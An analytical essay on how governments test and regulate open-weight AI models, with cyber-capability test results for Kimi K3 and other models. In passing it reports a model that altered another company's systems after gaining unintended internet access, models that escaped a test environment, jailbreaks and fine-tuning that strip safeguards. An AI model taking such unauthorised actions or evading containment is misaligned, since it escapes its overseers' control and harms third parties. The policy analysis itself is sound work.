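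MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, uses Meta's Muse Spark models to argue that an exemption for open models would be odd. During a security test, a contractor's mistake gave the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to excuse Meta from testing the new version as rigorously merely because anyone will be able to download it.

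The main objection to equal tests is that the same rule can affect open and closed developers very differently. Suppose two models are equally good at helping someone make a virus. The closed developer shows that its filters stop nearly every such request, and it passes. The open developer has equally good filters but can't promise that anyone will use them, so it fails. Anthropic's framework would hold models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards, but one of its grounds for action is that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its active safeguards. Under that rule, an open model would often fail where an equally capable closed one passed. Supporters of equal tests can reply that this is correct because the open model is riskier, while open developers can reply that it would keep them permanently behind the frontier. I think both are right, and the choice between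 them depends on how dangerous the capability is.

The guest essay in AI Frontiers makes this complaint about export controls, licensing and liability. Closed developers keep control of their models and can comply more easily, while open developers may be held responsible for what others do with theirs. The essay doesn't extend the complaint to independent tests before release, which it calls "relatively straightforward", so its position is closer to Amodei's than the public dispute suggests.

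Cost is another part of the objection. Large closed developers already employ the lawyers and security staff that a certification process would require, and Axios expects start-ups and open-source developers to find it much harder to comply. Sacks warns that models would queue for approval at "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He calls Amodei's strategy regulatory capture, meaning that a company gets the government to write rules its competitors can't afford to follow.

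Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller rivals. The June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Hassabis would exempt any model that scores below the frontier on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Either rule would exempt most university groups and start-ups.

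These exemptions address the complaint about small developers fairly well, but they don't help open developers with frontier models. AI Frontiers calls this a "regulatory cliff" because a developer that crosses the threshold suddenly faces obligations it may have no clear way to meet.

Exemptions based on money can also cover dangerous models. The harm a published model can do does not depend on its developer's wealth, and Amodei says that distillation lets developers build much better models than their chips would ordinarily allow. A small company could therefore publish a very capable model and remain outside the June framework, although his July statement would require the model to be tested. The framework says that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. There is a good case for using one for open weights from the start, even though it would require some preliminary testing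 to find out which models it covers.

A different objection is that tests of open models go out of date. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap* (2026), the researcher Burak Oktenli defends the US government's decision to exclude open-weight models from its voluntary testing programme. Oktenli argues that once a model is public, people fine-tune it, connect it to tools and produce thousands of variants, so a test of the original could be obsolete within days and give users false confidence. Oktenli would focus testing on the systems people actually run, with their tools and permissions.

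That would work for a bank's customer-service agent, but a criminal won't submit a private system for testing. Developers can instead try to create the dangerous variants themselves before release. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recounts how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks, judged that even this version was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and then published the original. Hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed soon appeared, as OpenAI had reason to expect. Tests like this can't anticipate every later improvement, but they don't assume that the safeguards will survive. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

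This last detail points to a problem for any national rule. Amodei argues that banning Chinese models in American businesses wouldn't stop attackers. American tests wouldn't stop them either if a foreign developer can skip the tests and publish anyway. He accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and hopes that a shared interest in preventing biological attacks makes this possible. MacCarthy adds that a government can order hosting sites and cloud companies within its jurisdiction not to offer a model that has failed testing. That could seriously limit the use of a model the size of K3, which few people can run without renting machines. It would have much less effect on a model that fits on a single graphics chip, because people could share and run it without hosting sites or cloud companies.

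## What governments count as the risk

Public bodies have different views on what restrictions on open-weight models should protect people from. Some worry mainly about misuse, where someone uses a model to attack third parties. Others worry about harm to organisations that run a foreign developer's model, which might contain hidden behaviours or insecure files. Officials also want to keep their country's technological lead and avoid depending on a few suppliers that could later raise prices or cut off access. Publishing the weights makes some of these problems worse and others better.

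| Concern | Who bears the harm | What publishing the weights changes |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Third parties, such as a company whose files an attacker locks | More risk, because the developer can't monitor or ban users |
| Foreign supplier | Organisations that run the model, and their customers | Less risk of leaking data to the developer; hidden behaviours remain |
| Technological lead | The country whose developers are ahead | Competitors everywhere can study and build on the model |
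| Dependence | Customers of a dominant supplier | Less risk for the copy they hold; they still need the supplier for later versions |

Misuse risk and foreign-supplier risk are easy to confuse because Chinese models raise both. Suppose an American hospital uses a Chinese open-weight model to summarise patient notes. If it switches to an American model, it avoids anything the Chinese developer may have hidden in the old one. But a criminal can still use the Chinese model to write malware and attack the hospital with it.

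Openness also reduces the risk of exposing private data while increasing the risk of criminal misuse. If the hospital used the Chinese developer's own app, its patient notes would pass through that company's computers, but the company could watch for criminals and close their accounts. With downloaded copies, the notes stay in the hospital, but nobody monitors what criminals do with their copies.

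A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party covers all four concerns. The committees spent seven months examining why American companies adopt Chinese models, and obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American systems.

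The committees distinguish the concerns more clearly in their recommendations than in their warnings. They want to build an American alternative, which would reduce dependence. They also want to find out which models organisations are running, which mostly addresses concerns about foreign suppliers. Sharing information about threats and strengthening defences would partly address misuse, and punishing the illicit extraction of American models' capabilities would protect the technological lead.

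The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is a good warning about dependence but is weaker on security, since a downloaded model can run without contacting its developer. The committees argue that models are worse in one respect, because someone can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. That is a problem for buyers who want to know what they are running, but it would also apply to a French or American model.

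### American policy before Kimi K3

In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, weighed the dangers of open weights, such as help with weapons and hacking, against the benefits for research and competition. It judged a release by its marginal risk, and found too little evidence to justify restricting the weights of the models then available. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act if the risk grew.

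This was a reasonable response to the models of 2024, and it did not rule out restrictions. However, evidence of misuse could inform decisions only about the next release.

In 2025, parts of the Trump administration turned to a narrower question, which was what to do about Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four proposals, all from unnamed sources:

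- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies generally need a licence to supply.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory about threats from Chinese developers.
- The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
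- Commerce circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

The advisory and the liability rule clearly concerned foreign suppliers, and the supply-chain rules probably did too. The Entity List can serve several purposes. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four proposals. None of the proposals would have done much to stop a criminal who had already downloaded a Chinese model.

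The executive order that President Trump signed in early June 2026 was aimed much more at misuse. It asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government, which could have access for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters that the order also covered "open-source scanning and deconfliction", and that the United States needed to secure and bolster its open-source ecosystem. Semafor reported that an unnamed senior official at the same briefing left open further action on Chinese models.

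Within days, the government also showed that it had much more power over closed models than open ones. The order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June was an export control. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use them, even inside the United States. American export rules generally don't cover published information, but Khawam thinks they can still reduce the risks of open weights, though only if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

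### Kimi K3 and the charge of theft

Moonshot's announcement of K3 in mid-July revived the dropped proposals. Some officials who had resisted them had left, and Axios reported that "ban momentum" was picking up. But the administration's main public complaint was about distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" when Chinese firms did this.

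The officials made these accusations a few days before Moonshot published K3's weights. They objected to how Moonshot had trained the model, and their complaint would have applied equally if K3 had stayed closed. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, the administration was backing open-weight models at the same time, and Kratsios praised legitimate distillation as part of "this open innovation ecosystem". So the policy was mainly about technological advantage, although publicity made it look like a judgement on open weights.

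It is also unclear how much of K3's quality comes from distillation. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites two sceptics, the researcher Nathan Lambert and Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI. Ball's doubts are notable because OpenAI would benefit if Washington acted against its Chinese competitors.

In late July, Uren thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. By mid-October it had not listed any over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes technical defences at American companies, limits on government purchasing and support for domestic open models. The purchasing limits protect government offices from a foreign supplier, and support for domestic models reduces dependence on foreign ones.

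Listing might not have kept Americans away from the models anyway. The list mainly restricts what American companies supply to a listed firm, and downloading published files supplies it with very little. A listing may deter cautious companies, but it doesn't remove the weights from the internet. Axios reported that listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence, but Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face could still use Zhipu's GLM 5.2 to analyse its own July intrusion.

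Restrictions on computing power could have a larger effect. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a clampdown on Chinese developers' access to chips and American models, which includes a rule the Commerce Department introduced in November. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months or so to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

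The restrictions are meant to preserve an American lead, but they could also reduce misuse by delaying the strongest open-weight models. They might reduce it more effectively than any of the proposals aimed at American users, because a delayed model is unavailable to criminals too.

### The August framework and its exemption

On 4 August, White House officials showed AI companies the framework for the reviews that the June order had called for. They did not publish it, so outsiders know about it only from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that posed national security risks, and that it did not clearly define those capabilities or risks. It also reportedly stated explicitly that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release.

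Axios wrote that the framework excludes open models, while Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, described an exemption for open models made by American companies. The difference may be small in practice, because the reviews depend on developers volunteering their models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He described the use of Chinese models as a separate fight about access and government purchasing.

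If misuse were the only concern, the exemption would be hard to defend. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first released the closed model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. But an American developer could apparently publish the weights of an equally capable model without review, even though it could never take them back.

There are two better explanations. One is that American open-weight models were behind the best closed ones, so exempting them may have seemed to add little risk. The other is that the administration wanted American developers to compete with Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed oligopoly more than Chinese competition. These reasons make sense as long as American open models stay behind, but they would not justify exempting a future model that was much better at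 hacking than anything already available.

Some officials seem to recognise this. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials at the August meeting told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on American reports, added that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities jumped.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the exemption still stands in December. The White House had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early December, a White House body called the SI Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The administration's oversight appears to have grown since August, but it is unclear whether a developer planning to publish weights now needs a review.

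### What Congress has proposed

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broad bills on frontier AI that Congress is considering. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. Its July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. Help with developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons could count, so the bill clearly covers misuse. But thousands of small frauds committed with a model's help might not meet the definition, even if the losses totaled more than $1 billion, because they would not come from one incident.

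*Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a bill that would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The framework would have to cover incident response and the security of the model's weights. Weight security makes sense for a closed developer, or for an open one before release, but once the weights are published, anyone can download them and there is no theft to prevent. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

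Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including internal deployment. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

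Neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor the sponsors' announcement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions open weights. This omission does not establish that open models are exempt. If the rules did apply equally, approval before release would work for both open and closed models, at least for the version the developer submitted. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to stop a dangerous model would work only on closed ones. It would also be unclear who counts as the developer under the Act's liability rule if a stranger's modified copy caused harm.

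A smaller bill depends even more on developers controlling their models. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The sponsors were responding to OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment, so they were worried about both models acting on their own and people misusing them. Developers can't slow or stop copies on other people's machines, so unless the final text makes an exception, the duty could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any model it covers.

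### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It covers them wherever their developers are based, so a Chinese open-weight model and a French one are subject to the same rules. These rules began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

Ordinary open models get a partial exemption. Their developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or an information package for companies that build on the model. Developers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

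A model qualifies only if its developer publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or makes companies with many users negotiate separately. Some of the new Chinese licences that the House committees describe would probably fail this test, even though anyone can download the models.

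The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, roughly meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The threshold measures training computation, not model size. A model like K3, which uses only a few of its experts for each token, needs far less arithmetic than it would if it used all 2.8 trillion of its parameters every time.

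The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) applies these categories. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to demonstrate that they comply. Its transparency section exempts open models without systemic risk, its copyright section applies to all developers, and its safety and security section applies only to models with systemic risk. The final code, published in July 2025, kept this division.

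| Duty under the AI Act | Ordinary open model | Open model with systemic risk | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Exempt | Required | Prepare it before release |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Required | Required | Does not need control over users |
| Tests and risk assessment | Not required | Required | Test before release, including some altered versions |
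| Reducing systemic risks | Not required | Required | Train safeguards in, though users may remove them |
| Reporting serious incidents | Not required | Required | Report what others disclose; private use is invisible |
| Protecting the weights | Not required | Required | Prevent theft until publication |

The code deals with some of these difficulties. Developers who sign it have to protect the weights only until they publish them. But it also expects safeguards to withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer distributes the model. This standard could be hard to meet for a dangerous open model. The Act never prohibits open release, but a developer that can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level without monitoring its users may have to keep the weights private.

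The Commission's strongest remedy, asking a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, also depends on the developer controlling the model. The developer of an open-weight model can hardly do any of these once other people have copies.

Another gap concerns modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. This exempts small companies that adapt a model for customer service, but it would usually also exempt someone who fine-tunes away a model's refusals using little computing power, even though the new version may be more dangerous than the original. Ordinary criminal law still applies to anyone who uses the modified model for a crime.

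### China's support for openness, and its limits

China's leader, Xi Jinping, said in July that countries must encourage open source, cooperation and sharing in AI. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks some observers read too much into that line when they took it as a decision to keep publishing weights whatever the risk. The same speech called for greater awareness of risks and for AI that stays secure and controllable, and China's main regulation on generative AI commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security.

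China has gained a lot from open-weight releases, which put Chinese technology into products around the world, win goodwill and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. Webster adds that a shortage of chips makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve many users while training their next model, and that publishing the weights lets others supply the computing power. If so, American chip restrictions may delay Chinese models and also make their developers more likely to publish them.

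The House committees think China is deliberately trying to make other countries dependent on its technology. They cite the State Council's instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with a lasting attachment to Chinese technology. This is decent evidence that officials want influence, though the companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to publish their models.

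China's security rules are strictest for AI services offered inside the country. Providers there face extensive rules on censorship and monitoring, and people generally have to verify their identity to get online. These controls don't extend to weights run abroad. Developers train some political restraint into the models, but no Chinese provider monitors the requests of someone in Brazil who runs K3 privately.

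Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to stop open releases, because the state already monitors the platforms that dissidents would need to reach many people. He finds it more plausible that officials will change course if cyberattacks using open models start to threaten Chinese interests. In that case, their main concern would be misuse, as it is for AISI and Amodei.

In October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and give other open-source exports a simpler licensing process. It would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The ministry said one aim was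 to prevent misuse, and controls like these would also help protect China's technological position.

Under this plan, Moonshot could keep selling foreigners access to a hosted model without an export licence, but it might need one to publish the weights of a new model that used a listed technology. K3's weights are already public, so the draft would not affect them. Until the ministry adopts a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

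The draft matters to other governments because Beijing can act before publication, when control is still possible. Webster is confident that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, whereas Washington and Brussels are mostly limited to restricting what happens in their own markets after release. But a simpler licence could turn out to be a formality, and Beijing may disagree with Washington about which models are too dangerous to share.

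### The United Kingdom's advisory approach

The United Kingdom has no law requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights. Its government works mainly through AISI, which concentrates on misuse and can only advise. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested K3's hacking abilities and rated the model significantly below other frontier models. American officials accused Moonshot of theft the same month, but the tests didn't address that accusation, since K3 could be a poor hacking tool and still owe much of its ability to distillation.

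## How much danger an open release adds

The marginal risk of Moonshot's decision to publish K3's weights is the danger it added beyond what attackers could already do. K3's test scores can't measure this alone, because they only describe what the model can do. The NTIA, in its 2024 report, and Buytaert both treat marginal risk as the right thing to measure. But people who agree on that can still reach opposite conclusions, because they compare the release with different alternatives.

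### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method. The team of 25 included many academics as well as staff of Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative.

1. Name the threat. Who is the attacker, what resources do they have, and how would they use the model?
2. Estimate the existing risk. How much harm of this kind happens without open models?
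3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through the steps for automated tools that find software vulnerabilities, which could serve attackers ranging from lone hackers to governments. Hackers already had free kits for probing networks and "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program strange inputs until one makes it crash. Defenders had the same tools, several layers of security, and bounties for outsiders who report flaws. The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for vulnerabilities with an open model, and they thought defenders could use models to improve their own tools. They concluded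 that open models added little risk in this area.

They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. People could already make these with Photoshop, but it took skill. With open image models, someone could tune a version to one victim, which a non-expert could then use easily. Many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. There were already victims, and good defences were hard to find.

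Kapoor and colleagues stated that their conclusion about hacking depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on better models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence. After Mythos, the last assumption now looks much shakier. The sixth step of the method makes it clear when someone needs to redo the estimate, so this isn't a fault in the method.

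Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and judged six incomplete. They stressed that these six couldn't show by themselves that open models had increased the risk to society, though being incomplete didn't make them wrong. It would be equally mistaken to treat an incomplete study as evidence that the risk is low.

Even a complete analysis wouldn't settle whether to publish a model. The method doesn't include a way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the drawbacks of holding a model back, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

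### What to compare a release with

The fourth step asks what open models add, but the answer depends on the baseline. For K3, at least five comparisons are reasonable.

| Compared with | What K3's weights add for an attacker |
|---|---|
| Web search and older hacking tools | A system that can plan and carry out parts of an attack itself |
| K3 as a hosted service | Privacy and freedom from bans, but no new ability |
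| The best American hosted models | Less ability, but no filters, monitoring or account |
| GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | A moderate gain in ability |
| A world where nobody publishes capable weights | Everything that private copies of K3 and its predecessors can do |

Web search was a natural baseline when people mostly worried about models giving out dangerous information. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that an open model could accurately describe pandemic viruses, but so could public websites. Web search makes less sense as a baseline for hacking, because a search engine can't break into a network.

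The comparison with hosted models depends on how well those models' safeguards work. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported sceptics' point that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic announced in April, on a range of hacking benchmarks. If criminals can easily trick a model like GPT-5.5 into helping them, they already have something better than K3, and K3's weights add little danger. If they can't, K3 may be the most capable model they can use freely.

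The safeguards on hosted models have been improving, although AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. For some kinds of request, one model took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. As hosted models become harder to misuse, the marginal risk of an open-weight model can rise even though its weights haven't changed.

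A release usually looks fairly safe when compared with earlier open models, because most new models are only somewhat better than the last. OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it judged that even a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models.

How much risk an open release adds depends on what would have happened without it. If Moonshot had kept K3's weights private, another company might have published an equally good model a month later, in which case K3's release added only a month of extra risk. If nobody else was close to publishing one, the release added far more.

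The added danger also depends on the attacker. A large intelligence agency has its own experts and tools, so K3 probably adds little to what it can already do. An amateur would gain more from automated help but can't afford to run K3 privately. K3 may be most useful to organised criminals who can pay for the machines but struggle to recruit skilled hackers.

### How small additions accumulate

Suppose a criminal has a 2% chance of breaking into a typical small company. Ten developers publish a model one after another, and each model raises that chance by half a percentage point. A regulator blocks any release that adds at least one percentage point to the risk from models already available. All ten pass, and the criminal's chance is now 7%. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a month, successful break-ins rise from 200 to 700, although each release looked minor when the regulator approved it.

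This happens because each public model becomes part of the baseline, what attackers "already have", and the regulator compares the next model with it. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase over many releases.

A regulator could avoid the problem by also measuring the total increase since some fixed date. If it allowed a total of three points, the first six models would use up the allowance and the regulator would block the seventh. The seventh developer could fairly complain that its model was no more dangerous than the first. Pollution limits have the same drawback, since the last factory to apply may be no dirtier than the others, but governments still find them useful.

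A common reply is that one developer's restraint changes little if its rivals publish anyway. Suppose the tenth developer in the example holds back, and a rival publishes an equally capable model three months later. Holding back prevents 50 successful attacks in each of those months, or 150 in total, and makes no difference after that. Meanwhile, the developer has lost customers, and defenders have spent three months without the model.

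The reply is often correct about a single developer. But all ten could make the same argument, and if they all act on it, together they add the full five points. This is a reason to make rules cover every developer, not to go without rules. The argument is also much weaker for whichever developer is ahead, because if no rival can match its model for a year, holding the model back prevents a year of added harm.

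The example leaves out defenders. If companies use the same models to fix their systems, the earlier half-points may shrink, and the total could be well below five. It could also exceed five if attackers combine models that are good at different things.

### How far open models trail at hacking

People often judge marginal risk by the capability lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to match a closed model's abilities. AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from its July 2026 study of two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

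The main part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, which test skills such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of them, while the hardest eight required more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, published in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

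AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a planned 32-step attack route that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The estimated lag of four to seven months therefore applies to the best open-weight model at the time, and others were further behind.

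AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results on the narrow tasks because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long job. An attacker might be able to fix the second problem with a better harness, without improving the model.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to use. At list prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help with tasks the model sometimes completes, but not with tasks beyond its ability. AISI ran the open models on other companies' machines, so its own costs may have been different.

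AISI's unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a longer lag of six to ten months. The lag may really have narrowed, but the evidence comes from only a few models. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what the open models could do, because it didn't tune its set-up to maximize their performance. It also warned that the results don't indicate whether open models will reproduce the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

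The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately, on its own servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated the model as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. Overall, the model matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

The lag can look shorter on public tests because developers may have trained on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Z.AI said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private.

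A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. The open model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on one measure, but it scored only 21% on CAISI's test of writing exploits, against 57% for Mythos Preview, a closed model about two months older. The gap was this large despite the short lag because closed models had improved so much in the spring.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before K3's weights were released, and the two agencies updated it in August. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

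One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, so it starts from a known flaw and tries to turn it into the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program or reading memory it shouldn't be able to reach.

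K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the average for the top American models as 76%. (CAISI alone had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% two weeks before the joint test, so differences of a few points shouldn't carry much weight.)

The difference was clearest at the last stage, arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any program. K3 often got part of the way to a serious attack on V8, but it didn't reach this stage on any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20.

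| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, but this doesn't mean it did half the work. According to TechInformed, the steps are checkpoints of unequal size, and the later ones take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

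The agencies turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters around the model, to measure the models' full abilities. The public versions have those safeguards on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The scores therefore show that the American models are better at hacking, but a criminal who can't get past their filters might still get more help from K3.

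The Last Ones is also much easier to attack than a well-run company. It has no security staff or defensive software, and models aren't penalised for actions that would set off alarms. Its designers deliberately left a route for the attacker to find. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. Plenty of real organisations have networks like that, but the test can't show how K3 would do against a well-defended organisation such as a bank.

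### Why people read the scores differently

People who favour open release can find a lot of reassurance in these results. K3 was the most capable open-weight model the agencies had tested, but it was far behind closed models that defenders could use. It couldn't finish a single V8 exploit, even when given the patch. Its release added modest ability beyond that of GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. Restricting K3 would have denied hospitals and researchers a good model to prevent what looks like a small increase in danger.

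People who favour caution will point to the one complete attack in ten attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. That figure is rough, because with only ten attempts as evidence the true success rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%, and a real company might notice the first failure and block the rest. But software can attack thousands of companies, and many small ones have nobody monitoring for attacks.

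The comparison with GLM-5.2 can also support caution. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 only about six weeks before K3's weights appeared, and in that time the average step reached on the network rose from 11 to 17. A critic would see this as one of the small additions in the invented example above.

Part of the disagreement is about how well the safeguards on closed models work. If they are weak, K3 adds little danger, but only because attackers can already use something better. If they work well, K3's lower ability matters more, because nothing better is freely available to criminals. So people who argue that closed models' safeguards are easy to evade can't consistently argue that K3's low scores show we are safe.

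K3's weakness at hacking may also have been easy to correct. The Decoder suggests that K3 did poorly at hacking, despite strong general scores, because Moonshot trained it largely on outputs from Anthropic's Claude models that covered other subjects. This assumes that the disputed accusation of distillation is true. If the explanation is right, K3 lacked training in hacking more than underlying ability, and a later version or someone else's fine-tuning could add that training.

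### The next open models

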